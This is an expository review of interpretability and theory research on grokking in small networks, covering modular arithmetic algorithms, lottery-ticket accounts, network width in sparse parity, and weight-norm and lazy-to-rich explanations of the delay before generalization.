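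Architecture strongly influenced which algorithm a network used. Zhong and colleagues trained transformers with attention rates from 0, where the network weights both input numbers equally, to 1, which is normal attention. The transformers mostly used Pizza at low rates and Clock at high rates. In wider networks, the switch to Clock came at a higher rate.

The seed still made some difference. At a width of 1,024 with normal attention, Zhong and colleagues obtained a Pizza network after several tries. Because they trained on the whole training set at every step, the difference could have come from the starting weights or the data split, but not from batch order. One network is also too few to estimate how often this happens.

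The comparison of Clock and Pizza leaves out most of the trained networks. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers and 6% to 12% of the deeper ones met the strict criterion for circular embeddings. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve. The attention rate varied along with the seed in these experiments, so it is unknown how much of this variety came from the seed.

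Zhong and colleagues also give a lottery-ticket account of one Pizza network. They conjecture that its three main frequencies were winning tickets at initialization, and that training then added three helper frequencies for the pairs that the main ones handled badly. Weight decay later made the helpers unimportant. They observed one helper early in training, when removing it lowered accuracy from 99.7% to 97.9%. But they did not test whether the starting weights predicted the main frequencies. Ding and colleagues ran something closer to that test a year later.

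Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, dispute the division into Clock and Pizza methods. They trained hundreds of networks and studied the neurons that share a frequency as one group. In the first layer, each neuron receives roughly the sum of one wave for a and one for b. In transformers with either kind of attention, the two waves usually have nearly the same phase, so the group's inputs form a flat disc, as in Pizza. They found the same disc in a Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published.

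By contrast, in networks that join the two embeddings end to end, as those of Ding and colleagues do, the phases for a and b were largely independent, and the inputs formed a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues repeated the analysis with 100 seeds for each architecture and depth, and the shape in the first layer depended mostly on the architecture. By this measure, the seed has little influence on the type of algorithm.

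The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Zhong and colleagues classify networks mainly by their outputs and gradients, while Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues look mainly at the first layer. Two networks could form the same disc in the first layer and process it differently afterwards. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm* uses a broader definition, under which both methods are versions of one algorithm in which each neuron responds to a limited set of possible answers and several frequencies together narrow the set to one. Whether a seed can change the algorithm therefore depends partly on how broadly "algorithm" is defined.

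### Networks that learn to combine permutations

Research on other tasks shows more clearly how much of a network's solution the random seed can determine. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained small networks to combine members within each of several mathematical groups. A group is a set of operations with a rule for combining any two of them. For example, the group S5 consists of the 120 ways to reorder five objects, and combining two of them means doing one after the other.

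The counterparts of frequencies on these tasks are irreducible representations. A representation assigns a matrix to every operation so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining their operations. The irreducible ones are the building blocks of all the others. The simplest useful one for S5, called sign, records only whether a reordering takes an even or an odd number of swaps. Two others, the standard representation and its product with sign, use four-by-four matrices.

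Across 50 seeds on S5, networks most often learned two representations, usually sign and standard, but which ones and how many they learned varied. Some networks learned five-dimensional representations, but none learned the six-dimensional one. Chughtai and colleagues count a representation as learned if its correlation with the outputs exceeds 0.005, so some counted representations may have contributed very little.

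Networks learned the standard representation more often than its sign-multiplied version, although the sign-multiplied version performs better for the same total weight size. Chughtai and colleagues suggest that lottery tickets in the starting weights might make the learned representations predictable, but they did not test this.

They also trained two architectures on seven groups, with four seeds each, and identified the same algorithm every time, in which the network turns the two inputs into matrices, multiplies them and compares the result with each possible answer. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, studied the same architecture on S5 and on S6, the reorderings of six objects, and concluded instead that neurons sort reorderings into sets called cosets, such as all those that put object 5 first. The network then identifies the answer by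 its membership in enough of these sets. So even the finding that every seed leads to one algorithm depends on a disputed interpretation of the trained weights.

Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, try to calculate the final solution from the task before training. They look for representations that distinguish all 120 reorderings. The sign representation fails because it separates them into only two sets. The smallest that succeed are the two four-dimensional ones, each taking up 4² = 16 of the 120 dimensions available to the embedding. They report that new data splits changed the grokking delay by tens of thousands of steps, but the embeddings ended in the same subspace.

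For addition modulo 59, the same rule leaves 29 candidates instead of two, because every frequency distinguishes all 59 numbers and takes up two dimensions. On S5, however, the rule does not fully predict the outcome. Some of Chughtai and colleagues' networks learned five-dimensional representations, which take up 25 dimensions, so training does not always end at the smallest solution.

### What the learning rule selects

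The training method can change the final solution even when the starting weights stay the same. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) compared learning rules on addition modulo 31. A learning rule combines a method for calculating how each weight should change with an optimizer that turns this into an update. Their networks had two hidden layers of 256 neurons, and runs under different rules used the same starting weights and data split.

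Every rule that led to grokking produced the same wave-based algorithm, and none produced Pizza. The rules changed how many neurons carried it out. Sager and colleagues measure this with an effective neuron count, where aⱼ is the overall size of neuron j's outgoing weights:

effective count = (Σⱼ aⱼ)² / Σⱼ aⱼ²

Four neurons of equal size have an effective count of 4, while four with sizes 3, 3, 1 and 1 have a count of 64/20 = 3.2. With the Adam optimizer, the first hidden layer had an effective count of about 154 out of 256. When Sager and colleagues rescaled the learning signals to the same size for every neuron, the count rose to about 254 and test accuracy fell from 99.8% to 97.6%.

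The reason is again that growth competes with weight decay, so a neuron that receives a weak learning signal shrinks and drops out of the computation. When Sager and colleagues adjusted each neuron's weight decay instead of its learning signal, the computation spread out just as much. Switching a network to equal signals after it had grokked also raised the effective neuron count, from 60% of the layer to more than 95% within 300 epochs, while test accuracy stayed above 98%. The starting weights had therefore not fixed how many neurons the solution would use.

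The number of important frequencies also differed. Networks trained with Adam needed an average of 6.7 of their 15 frequencies to recover 95% of their test accuracy. Networks trained with deep feedback control, which calculates learning signals by steering the output towards a target, needed an average of 9.3.

The learning rule also affected whether networks generalized. Networks trained with feedback alignment, which passes error signals backwards through fixed random connections, fitted the training set but stayed near zero test accuracy for 15,000 epochs. So did networks trained with a method that uses only the sign of each gradient. Networks trained with Adam or one of eight other optimizers all grokked.

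Starting weights still influenced the details of the solution. Sager and colleagues trained networks with the same rule and data split, using the full training set at every step, so the seed changed only the initialization. The outputs of these networks had an average correlation of 0.446, similar to the correlations between networks trained with different rules (0.427 to 0.467). The effective neuron count, however, varied little between seeds. Most of these comparisons used only three seeds per rule, so they could easily have missed a rare seed that leads to a different algorithm, such as the one that gave Zhong and colleagues a Pizza network with normal attention.

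## Network width and the supply of well-placed neurons

Widening a layer adds neurons, each with its own random starting weights. If only a few sets of starting weights suit a task, a wider network is more likely to contain some of them, just as a person with more lottery tickets is more likely to hold a winning one. Width could then affect whether a network generalizes, and the random seed would matter less in a wide network than in a narrow one.

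Sparse parity is a good task for testing this because Edelman and colleagues define exactly which starting weights are lucky, calculate how often they occur and estimate how much data they save. On modular addition, neurons can't be clearly divided into lucky and unlucky, because every neuron starts with some of every frequency.

### Data, width, time and luck

A learner that has to find k relevant inputs among n could check every possible set in turn, which takes time. It could check them all at once, which takes a large network. Or it could check a random few and hope that the right one is among them, which takes luck. Edelman and colleagues combine these costs with the amount of data in a lower bound. For at least one parity, training has at most a probability δ of making any progress within T steps if

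rT / (τ²δ) ≤ ½ · C(n, k)

Here r is the number of weights in the network, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k inputs from n. The error in each entry of the gradient is τ, and reaching it takes about 1/τ² examples. Because this bound multiplies the resources together, a learner with half the data could compensate with twice as many weights or steps, or by accepting half the chance of success.

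The proof treats each gradient entry as one question about the labels. A parity's squared effect on any one entry, averaged over all possible parities, is at most 1/C(n, k). A run computes rT entries, so if r and T are small enough, some parity probably changes every entry by less than the error. The proof allows worst-case error, which can hide that parity completely, so training proceeds as it would if every label were zero.

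With n = 50 and k = 5, there are 2,118,760 possible sets. A network with 100 hidden neurons has about 5,200 weights, so for an even chance of success the bound requires T/τ², roughly steps times examples, to exceed about 100. Real training takes far more. The bound shows how the resources trade off, but it doesn't predict how much of each a real network needs.

A network with enough resources to escape the bound can still fail. If training leaves the hidden neurons almost unchanged and adjusts only how the network combines their outputs, learning takes on the order of nᵏ examples at any width. Extra width can therefore replace data only if training substantially changes the hidden neurons.

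### Why a lucky neuron needs fewer examples

To show that width can replace data, Edelman and colleagues study networks in which each hidden neuron starts with s weights of 1 and the rest at 0. If s is larger than k, the number of relevant inputs, a neuron is lucky when the s inputs with weight 1 include all the relevant ones.

With an odd number of inputs, such a neuron is active when more of them are +1 than −1, so it computes a majority vote. The gradient for a relevant input depends on the product of that input and the label, which equals the product of the other k − 1 relevant inputs. The training signal is half the correlation between this product and the majority vote. As more inputs are included in the vote, the relevant ones influence it less and the signal weakens.

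For example, suppose that n = 50 and k = 4:

| Inputs per neuron | Chance that they include all four relevant inputs | Size of the correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | about 1 in 97 | 0.0131 |
| 49 | 92% | 0.0024 |

Sampling error falls with the square root of the number of examples, so detecting the smaller correlation takes about 29 times as much data. A neuron with 17 inputs can therefore learn from much less data, but a network needs about 97 of these neurons to have, on average, one lucky neuron.

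In the full theorem, the required width is proportional to (n/s)ᵏ and the required number of examples is proportional to sᵏ⁻¹. With k = 4, halving s requires 16 times as many neurons but only one eighth as many examples.

The theorem assumes simplified training. In the first step, weight decay erases the hidden neurons' starting weights, leaving only the gradient. Later steps train only the output layer. The theorem shows that lucky neurons can let a wider network learn from less data, but it does not show that ordinary training uses them this way.

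### How many lucky neurons to expect

A neuron can also start with only s inputs, where s is smaller than the parity's k. It is lucky if all s are relevant, because training then only has to find the remaining k − s. Compared with dense starting weights, sparse ones reduce the required data by a factor of about nˢ but require about nˢ times as many neurons.

With n = 50, k = 5 and two non-zero weights per neuron, there are 1,225 possible pairs of inputs, and both inputs are relevant in ten of them. The chance that one neuron is lucky is 10/1,225, or about 0.8%, and the chance that at least one of r neurons is lucky is

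1 − (1 − 10/1,225)ʳ

| Width | Average number of lucky neurons | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 0.8 | 0.56 |
| 1,000 | 8.2 | 0.9997 |

These figures measure only one kind of luck, not a network's chance of success. A single lucky neuron may not be enough, because the proof for starting weights of this kind uses k + 1 lucky neurons, each with a suitable bias (a constant added to the neuron's total). The proof covers only even values of k and s. A network with no lucky neurons can still learn from enough data. Barak and colleagues found that even narrow networks learn parities when they receive fresh examples at every step.

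### The success frontier

Edelman and colleagues then tested ordinary training in about 200,000 runs. They varied the number of inputs (50 to 300), the number of relevant inputs (three or four), the training set size (100 to one million examples) and the network width (10 to 100,000 neurons). They trained 50 networks for each combination and counted a run as successful if its test error fell to 10% or less within 100,000 steps.

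Wider networks succeeded on smaller training sets. For some training-set sizes, the success rate rose from 0% in narrow networks to 100% in wide ones. Greater width almost never lowered the success rate, and the few exceptions, such as a drop from 98% to 96%, were small enough to be due to chance. Wider networks also learned in fewer steps. Many standard bounds on overfitting would predict the opposite, because a wider network has more capacity to memorize.

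More data helped less consistently. At some widths, the success rate rose, fell and rose again as the training set grew. Edelman and colleagues could not explain this, but they found that where these changes occurred depended on weight decay. Grokking appeared near the frontier, where the data were barely sufficient and learning took many more steps.

The frontier fits the idea that wide networks contain more lucky neurons, but some of the narrow networks' failures could come from their training settings. Edelman and colleagues chose the learning rate and weight decay that made networks with 10,000 neurons learn fastest, then used those settings at every width. Narrow networks might have done better with settings tuned for their width.

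Changing the starting weights gives more direct evidence. With many inputs, networks that failed from the usual dense weights often succeeded when each neuron started with just two non-zero weights. But the sparse weights may also have been larger. If both were 1, their L2 norm would be 1.41, compared with about 0.58 for a neuron's weights under the usual scheme. A comparison at equal norms would show how much of the benefit comes from sparsity.

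### Retraining the five largest neurons

If a wide network succeeds because of a few lucky neurons, those neurons should also succeed without the others. Edelman and colleagues tested this on a parity of five inputs out of 50, using a network with 100 hidden neurons that each started with two non-zero weights:

1. They trained the full network on a stream of fresh examples.
2. They kept the five neurons with the largest weight norms at the end and removed the other 95.
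3. They rewound the five neurons to their starting weights.
4. They retrained this small network several times with different seeds for stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which changed the training noise but not the starting weights.
5. For comparison, they trained networks of the same size with new random starting weights in each run.

The rewound network started with poor test error but improved quickly, unlike most of the networks with fresh weights.

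This is better evidence for favourable starting weights than the grokked tickets of Minegishi and colleagues, whose masks can contain much of the finished solution. Here the experimenters removed whole neurons, so training could affect the result only through the choice of five neurons out of 100. There are about 75 million such choices, or only 26 bits of information. The five neurons also kept their advantage when the training noise changed, as a lottery-ticket account predicts.

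The slow learning from fresh weights fits the calculation above, in which five new neurons have only about a 4% chance of including one with two relevant inputs. Checking the starting inputs of the five chosen neurons would show whether they had this advantage or a different one.

The experiment used fresh examples throughout, so it shows that some starting neurons learn faster than others, but not that they shorten a grokking delay.

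### The neurons that take over when a network groks

Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, studied parity networks that did memorize first. The networks had 1,000 hidden neurons and learned the parity of three of their 40 inputs from 1,000 fixed examples. To count the neurons a network was using, Merrill and colleagues removed those with the smallest incoming weights until removing any more would have changed a prediction.

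During memorization, the networks depended on a large share of their neurons. When test accuracy jumped, the number of neurons they depended on fell sharply, ending at 6, 6, 6, 8 and 8 in five runs. The weights of these few neurons grew rapidly, while most of the others shrank towards zero. The remaining neurons became worse at reproducing the full network's predictions, so those predictions had come to depend on a sparse subnetwork instead of a dense one.

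The final sizes suggest how the networks compute the parity. Three inputs have eight possible combinations, so a network can use one neuron to recognize each. Merrill and colleagues also constructed solutions with six and four neurons. Training never produced the four-neuron solution, so it does not always reach the smallest one. Networks that found the same three inputs could also end up with different internal solutions.

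The average norm of the successful neurons stayed close to that of the other neurons until shortly before the jump in test accuracy. Their starting weights could still have pointed in a useful direction, but Merrill and colleagues did not test this by rewinding the neurons to those weights and retraining them. They also used only one width, so the experiment does not show that a network with 1,000 neurons succeeds more often than one with 100.

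### Different neurons, not just more of them

Some tasks need several neurons in different places. *Tilting the Odds at the Lottery* (2024) examines a task with four clusters of data, one in each quadrant of a plane, where opposite clusters share a label. It describes earlier work showing that a network may never recover if several neurons start near the same cluster and none start near another.

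If each neuron starts in a random quadrant, four neurons cover all four quadrants only 9% of the time, while ten neurons do so 78% of the time. A larger network is therefore more likely to start with at least one neuron near every cluster, even though each individual neuron is no more likely to be well placed.

A wider layer can also give training more neurons to spread features across. In one trained example from *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*, one neuron would have had to carry the patterns for four logical clauses, but training moved one of those patterns to another neuron.

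Singh, De Llanza and Buckley (2026), in *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories*, replace the number of neurons with a measure of their diversity, called effective width. It is the smallest number of independent functions that can be combined to approximate every neuron's output, so a thousand identical neurons have an effective width of 1.

For learning a parity from N fresh examples with non-negative starting weights, they derive a trade-off between data and effective width R:

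N · R ≈ nᵏ⁻¹

This leaves out logarithmic terms and constants that depend on k. With ten times as much diversity, a network can therefore learn from about a tenth of the data. Once the relevant inputs are known, a network needs only about k neurons to represent the parity. Finding a solution can take many more neurons than representing it, which fits the networks of Merrill and colleagues that started with 1,000 neurons and ended up using six or eight.

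The construction behind this trade-off uses neurons that Edelman and colleagues count as unlucky in their proof. If a neuron reads all but one of the relevant inputs, its gradient points to the missing one. Singh and colleagues choose the neurons' inputs so that, for every possible parity and every relevant input in it, some neuron reads all the other relevant inputs but not that one. This choice involves no randomness, so random starting weights are only one way to provide the necessary variety.

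Their analysis also suggests that width has a disadvantage. Once the effective width is close to the number of training examples, the output layer may be able to fit the training set before the hidden neurons have found the relevant inputs. A wider network could therefore memorize earlier and show a grokking delay that is absent in a narrower one.

### Reliability on modular arithmetic

Studies of how network width affects learning on modular arithmetic measure the grokking delay, reliability (the share of seeds that generalize within the time allowed) or speed (how soon they generalize). A wider network can be more reliable and faster but still have a longer delay.

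On modular addition, width can improve accuracy without any lucky neurons. Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, built networks for addition modulo 97 directly from ideal cosine waves with random phases and did not train them. Their average accuracy depended on the width and the activation function:

| Hidden neurons | ReLU | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4% | 20% |
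| 64 | 37% | 96% |
| 128 | 75% | 99.97% |
| 256 | 98% | 100% |
| 512 | 99.99% | 100% |

The neurons' combined support for the right answer grows in proportion to the number of neurons, while their combined phase-dependent error grows only with the square root of that number. Quadrupling the number of neurons therefore doubles the ratio of support to error. A wide network may also contain every frequency, but averaging over neurons would help even if some were missing.

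Training can arrange the phases better than chance. Swaroop took trained networks with 256 ReLU neurons and replaced their weights with ideal cosines, keeping the trained frequencies and phases. These networks averaged 99.96% test accuracy, compared with 98% for equally wide networks with random phases, so a trained network probably needs fewer neurons than the table suggests.

After training on 30% of the addition table, the networks averaged 99.98% test accuracy across 15 seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.01 percentage points. At that width, the seed had almost no effect on whether they generalized.

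More training data can make up for a small network on modular arithmetic too, so a failure that seems to come from the network's size can come from a shortage of data. Ootani trained the 11,856-parameter transformer on (a·b + c·d) modulo 10, which has 10,000 possible inputs. When about 8% of the inputs were used for training, none of ten seeds reached 70% accuracy on held-out inputs. Four did with 20%, and all ten did with 30%.

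Comparing the reliability of two widths takes many seeds. Ootani estimates that even with ten seeds, a success rate has a margin of error of about 15 to 30 percentage points.

### How much sooner wider networks generalize

Two studies found that wider networks generalize sooner on modular arithmetic, but the size of the effect differed greatly. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, trained networks with two hidden layers on addition modulo 113 and division modulo 97, at widths of 128, 256 and 512. The embeddings grew with the hidden layers. Of 356 completed runs, 297 generalized within 150,000 steps, and Kataria fitted this formula to them:

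T_grok ∝ H^(−0.27) · D^(−2.04) · η^(−0.50) · λ^(−0.64)

Here H is the width, D the fraction of the table used for training, η the learning rate and λ the weight decay. Doubling the width reduces the number of steps by a factor of about 1.2, while doubling the training data reduces it by a factor of about 4. Because the computation per step grows with the square of the width, a network twice as wide needs about 3.3 times as much computation in total.

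The estimate for width is rough. It comes from three widths and one seed per combination of settings, and its standard error of 0.10 is more than a third of the estimate itself. The formula also leaves out runs that had not generalized by the deadline, so it describes how quickly the successful runs generalized but not how reliably runs succeed.

The effect of width also depends on learning rate and weight decay. In an extended version of the formula, the interaction coefficient is +0.35 for width and learning rate, and −0.23 for width and weight decay. Because the formula predicts time, these signs mean that wider networks gain less from a higher learning rate and more from stronger weight decay. Kataria describes the opposite for both.

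*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* reports a much larger effect in small transformers learning modular division, where generalization time is roughly inversely proportional to the number of parameters raised to the power 1.11. With p = 113, a transformer with 128-dimensional embeddings has about 3.8 times as many parameters as one with 64-dimensional embeddings, and the formula predicts that it generalizes in about 4.4 times fewer epochs. If the computation per epoch grows in proportion to the number of parameters, the wider transformer needs slightly less computation in total. The increase in computation that Kataria found is therefore not a general rule.

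Adding layers does not have the same effect as adding neurons. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, four of five two-layer networks generalized within 400,000 steps, but none of five four-layer networks of the same width did. Three of five eight-layer networks generalized, but they were also twice as wide and had layer normalization and residual connections, which let signals bypass layers. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of depth from the effects of these other changes.

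### When greater width creates a delay

*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* also shows how a network can generalize sooner yet have a longer delay. The study trained transformers of many widths on half of the division table, with ten seeds per width. The smallest learned neither the training set nor the test set within the time allowed. Somewhat larger ones generalized without a delay in at least some runs, and even larger ones fitted the training set before the test set in every run.

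The explanation is that memorization speeds up more than generalization as the network grows. To measure memorization separately, the study trained networks of the same sizes on random labels, which contain no rule to learn. For p = 113, its fitted formulas give approximately these times:

| Embedding width | Time to memorize random labels | Time to generalize on division |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1,000 epochs | 175 epochs |
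| 128 | 14 epochs | 40 epochs |

At width 64, the network would learn the rule long before it could memorize the answers. At width 128, it would memorize the training set first, so generalization would lag behind memorization even though it came sooner than at width 64.

The formulas are only approximate. In the actual runs at width 64, all ten seeds had a delay, although the shortest was just three epochs. The study counts any positive gap between reaching 99% training accuracy and 98% test accuracy as a delay. A gap of three epochs may only mean that training accuracy rose slightly ahead of test accuracy while the network was learning the rule, so not all of the study's delays are comparable to those of Power and colleagues, which lasted hundreds of thousands of steps.

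A larger modulus can remove the consistent delay at every width. As p grows, the division table has more answers to memorize, while the fitted formula predicts slightly faster generalization. The study's predicted threshold was about p = 168, above which no width would produce a delay in every run. This was somewhat too low, because some widths still produced a delay in every run at p = 173, 181 and 191. None of the tested widths did at p = 193, 197 and 199.

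Near this boundary, runs at the same width may or may not have a delay. With p = 199 and an embedding width of 364, seven of ten seeds had one. The seed changed the starting weights, the data split, the batch order and the dropout, so any of these could have caused the difference between runs.

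## What decides when generalization arrives

A seed fixes the pattern of a network's starting weights but barely changes their overall size. In a network with 100,000 starting weights drawn from one normal distribution, the L2 norm differs between seeds by about 0.2%. An experimenter can change the initialization scale far more by multiplying every weight by two or eight. Most theories of grokking time concern the size of the weights and the pressure to shrink them, so evidence for these theories doesn't show that a lucky draw makes one seed grok sooner than another.

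### Starting with larger weights

The idea that large starting weights delay generalization goes back to Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*. They found the lowest training loss that a network could reach at each weight norm, and then measured its test loss. Above a certain norm, w_c, the training loss was always close to zero, but the test loss was low only near w_c. A network that starts well above w_c can therefore fit its training data with large weights and still generalize badly. From then on, the training examples provide almost no push, and weight decay slowly shrinks the weights. If γ is the rate of weight decay and w₀ the starting norm, the wait is about

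t ≈ ln(w₀/w_c) / γ

Halving the weight decay doubles the time until the network generalizes. Starting with a weight norm of eight times w_c instead of twice w_c triples that time, because ln 8 is three times ln 2.

Liu and colleagues tested this on small networks trained on 100 examples to imitate another random network. With starting weights at half the standard size, the networks generalized quickly at every weight decay tried. At twice the standard size, they did not generalize without weight decay. They generalized slowly with a little weight decay and sooner with more. The time to fit the training set did not depend on weight decay. The researchers also delayed generalization in networks that classified film reviews, using starting weights six times the standard size, and in networks that predicted a property of molecules, using weights three times the standard size.

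Networks grok modular addition even when their starting weights are not enlarged. Liu and colleagues attribute this to weight growth during memorization. A network that has not yet found a good way to represent the numbers needs large weights to fit the sums, so its weight norm rises well above the starting value, then falls below it as the network generalizes. When Liu and colleagues held the norm at a small value throughout training, the delay in generalization almost disappeared.

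The formula seems to predict the direction of the effect correctly, but not always its size. In *Tracing the Path to Grokking*, Salah and Yevick (2025) trained a network with 256 hidden neurons on addition modulo 53 and found that the delay grew almost linearly with the initialization scale. Under the formula, each doubling of the scale would add the same number of steps.

When Salah and Yevick drew every starting weight from between 0.4 and 0.8 instead of between −0.2 and 0.2, the network took longer to fit its training data, but the gap between training and test accuracy shrank. Starting weights between 1.6 and 2 greatly reduced test accuracy. The network still learned when they gave all the numbers the same starting embedding and left the other layers random, so a random embedding is not essential for learning. Ding and colleagues found, however, that it influences which frequencies survive.

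### From fixed features to learned ones

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, attribute the delay to features, the quantities that a network computes from its inputs. If small changes to the weights are enough to fit the training data, the network behaves almost like a linear model whose features stay as they were at initialization:

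f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x) · (w − w₀)

In lazy training, the weights stay so close to their starting values that the network's output is approximately linear in the weights: f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x) · (w − w₀). Here f(w, x) is the output for input x with weights w, w₀ is the list of starting weights, and ∇f is the list of rates at which the output changes with each weight. In rich training, the weights move far enough to change the network's features. A network groks if it first fits the training data with unsuitable starting features and learns better ones later.

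One of their examples is a target that depends on the square of a weighted sum of D inputs. A network needs on the order of D² training examples to learn this target with fixed features, but only on the order of D with learned features. If D = 100, these are roughly 10,000 and 100 examples, so a network trained on 1,000 examples could fit them early but generalize only once its features had changed.

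Kumar and colleagues controlled the delay before generalization by multiplying the network's output by a constant. With a large constant, tiny weight changes are enough to fit the data, so the features change slowly (lazy training) and the delay grows. A small constant removed the delay, even in the one-layer transformer that Nanda and colleagues had studied. In this account, larger starting weights delay generalization because they also make training lazier.

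This theory also covers cases that a falling weight norm cannot explain. Kumar and colleagues trained a two-layer network on modular arithmetic without weight decay, and it grokked while the norm rose. They mainly tracked loss instead of accuracy, so their delays are not directly comparable with those measured by accuracy thresholds.

The random draw could matter here because it affects how well the starting features suit the task. In the example with squared sums, however, the starting features depend only on averages over the hidden neurons, and these averages approach fixed values as the network gets wider. A wide network should therefore start with nearly the same features whatever the seed, while a narrow one could start with features that suit the task better or worse depending on the seed.

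### Circuits that need smaller weights

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain grokking as a competition between circuits, which are parts of a network that carry out particular calculations. One circuit is more efficient than another if it fits the training data equally well with smaller weights. A memorizing circuit has to store every example, so it needs larger weights as the training set grows, while a generalizing circuit needs about the same weights for any number of examples. Above some critical number of examples, the generalizing circuit is more efficient, so weight decay favours it. Generalization is delayed if the memorizing circuit forms faster.

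Varma and colleagues confirmed two predictions of this account. In ungrokking, a network that has already generalized loses test accuracy when training continues on too few examples. On many of their tasks, test accuracy fell to almost zero. In semi-grokking, a network trained on close to the critical number of examples reaches only partial test accuracy. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of AI models, still explains grokking through this competition.

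The critical number of training examples may differ between runs. One semi-grokking network reached about 70% test accuracy with around 2,000 examples, while ungrokking networks kept about 70% with 800 to 1,000. Varma and colleagues also describe a network that stayed at a middling accuracy before generalizing fully, and suggest that it first learned an inefficient generalizing circuit and then a more efficient one. If so, a random initialization that favours an inefficient set of frequencies could also delay generalization.

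The type of regularization also matters. When Nanda and colleagues replaced weight decay with an L1 penalty on the weights, no run grokked at any of the three strengths they tried. When they used dropout instead, the networks grokked with all three seeds. They suggest that the L1 penalty pushes a network to use few neurons, whereas the wave-based method for modular addition spreads its calculation over many.

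### Predicting the delay

In 2025, researchers still disagreed about whether the weight norm causes the delay. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) describes the causal relationship as unclear despite a widely observed correlation. In *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025), Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir proved that gradient flow with very weak weight decay has two phases. Training first reaches a solution almost as if there were no weight decay. After a time proportional to 1/λ, where λ is the weight decay, it begins to drift slowly towards solutions with smaller weights.

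Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay*, turned this picture into a formula for networks trained with AdamW:

t_gen − t_mem ≈ ln(V_mem / V⋆) / (2κηλ)

- **V_mem** is the squared L2 norm of the weights when the network has fitted its training data.
- **V⋆** is the squared norm at which test accuracy jumps.
- **η** is the learning rate, and **λ** is the weight decay.
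- **κ** corrects for AdamW, which shrinks the weights more slowly than plain gradient descent does. It is about 0.24 for a one-layer transformer.

If η = 0.001, λ = 1 and V_mem is ten times V⋆, the predicted delay is 2.303/0.00048, or about 4,800 steps. Doubling the weight decay halves the delay to 2,400 steps, while doubling V_mem raises it only to about 6,200.

Truong and colleagues estimated κ and V⋆ in one setting and used them to predict the delays of 26 runs in other settings. The longest delay was 41 times the shortest, and the predictions were off by 17.7% on average. Their earlier delay law had an average error of 34.6% in a test with 60 seeds. The newer formula still needs V_mem, which is unknown until the network has memorized its training data, so it cannot predict the delay from the starting weights alone.

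Another experiment changed training after memorization by either freezing the weight norm or switching off weight decay. None of the six altered runs grokked, while all three unaltered runs did. This is good evidence that weight decay was necessary in these networks, but it does not isolate the effect of the norm, because the weights also had to change direction by about 47 degrees and both interventions stopped them at about 12. In the pruning experiments, shrinking a dense network to a ticket's starting norm did not make it generalize as early as the ticket, so a smaller norm was not enough by itself.

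*A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* found a similar norm threshold across different networks. Five networks of width 512 generalized when the root-mean-square size of their weights fell to between 0.016 and 0.025, although their delays ranged from 12,000 to 180,000 steps. A ReLU network and a GELU network generalized at almost the same norm, but the ReLU network took 6.9 times as long. Such a threshold could explain why slower shrinkage means a longer delay, but with only one run per network, it could also reflect how small the weights of a finished solution usually are.

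Under the formula, doubling either the learning rate or the weight decay halves the delay. In Kataria's fit, doubling the learning rate reduced the time to generalization by only about 30%, and doubling the weight decay reduced it by about 36%. These effects may be weaker partly because Kataria measured the total time, which includes memorization, instead of the delay. In a small sample of runs with different settings, the norm at memorization was almost uncorrelated with when the networks generalized (rank correlation 0.06). Kataria reports that networks whose norm fell faster generalized sooner, but gives no correlation for this and elsewhere lists it as a prediction still to test.

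### A partial circuit or a random walk

These formulas describe how long the change takes, but they don't explain how the generalizing circuit begins. In *Grokking Grokking* (early 2022), Millidge proposed that a network finds the circuit by chance. A large network can fit its training set with many different combinations of weights, which may form one connected region. After the network fits the data, training noise moves its weights through this region until they reach a part that generalizes. If the generalizing solutions have small weights, weight decay would shorten the search by keeping the weights small. Millidge presented this account as speculation.

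Networks that have grokked rarely lose what they have learned if their training data stay the same, even though a random walk could just as easily lead away from a generalizing solution as toward one. Millidge's *Addendum to Grokking Grokking* (2023) suggests that noise pushes weights out of regions where the loss rises steeply and into flatter ones. Flat regions also take up more of weight space, and Millidge expects them to generalize better.

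Nanda and colleagues considered this idea alongside a lottery-ticket explanation. In that explanation, a randomly initialized network already contains rough pieces of many circuits. Training pushes the useful pieces in a consistent direction, while the pushes on useless ones average out to zero. As one piece improves, the others become more useful, so progress speeds up.

One example is an induction circuit, which continues a repeated sequence. If "7, 2, 8" appeared earlier and the sequence now reaches "7, 2", the circuit predicts 8. One attention head records which symbol came before each position, and another uses that record to find what followed the earlier 2. On random sequences with a repeated part, neither head helps without the other. But an untrained head that attends equally to all earlier positions already passes on a little information about the previous symbol. The other head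 can start to use this information, and improving either head then reduces the loss.

Nanda and colleagues argued against a pure random walk because the modular addition network made steady progress long before its test accuracy rose. They measured this with the five frequencies that the finished network used. Restricted loss is the loss when the output keeps only those frequencies, and excluded loss is the training loss when the output lacks them. Training went through three periods:

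| Passes through the data | What changed |
|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | The network memorized its training set without using the five frequencies. |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, while test loss stayed high. The network was coming to rely on the five frequencies. |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | The memorized solution faded, the weight norm dropped sharply and test loss fell. |

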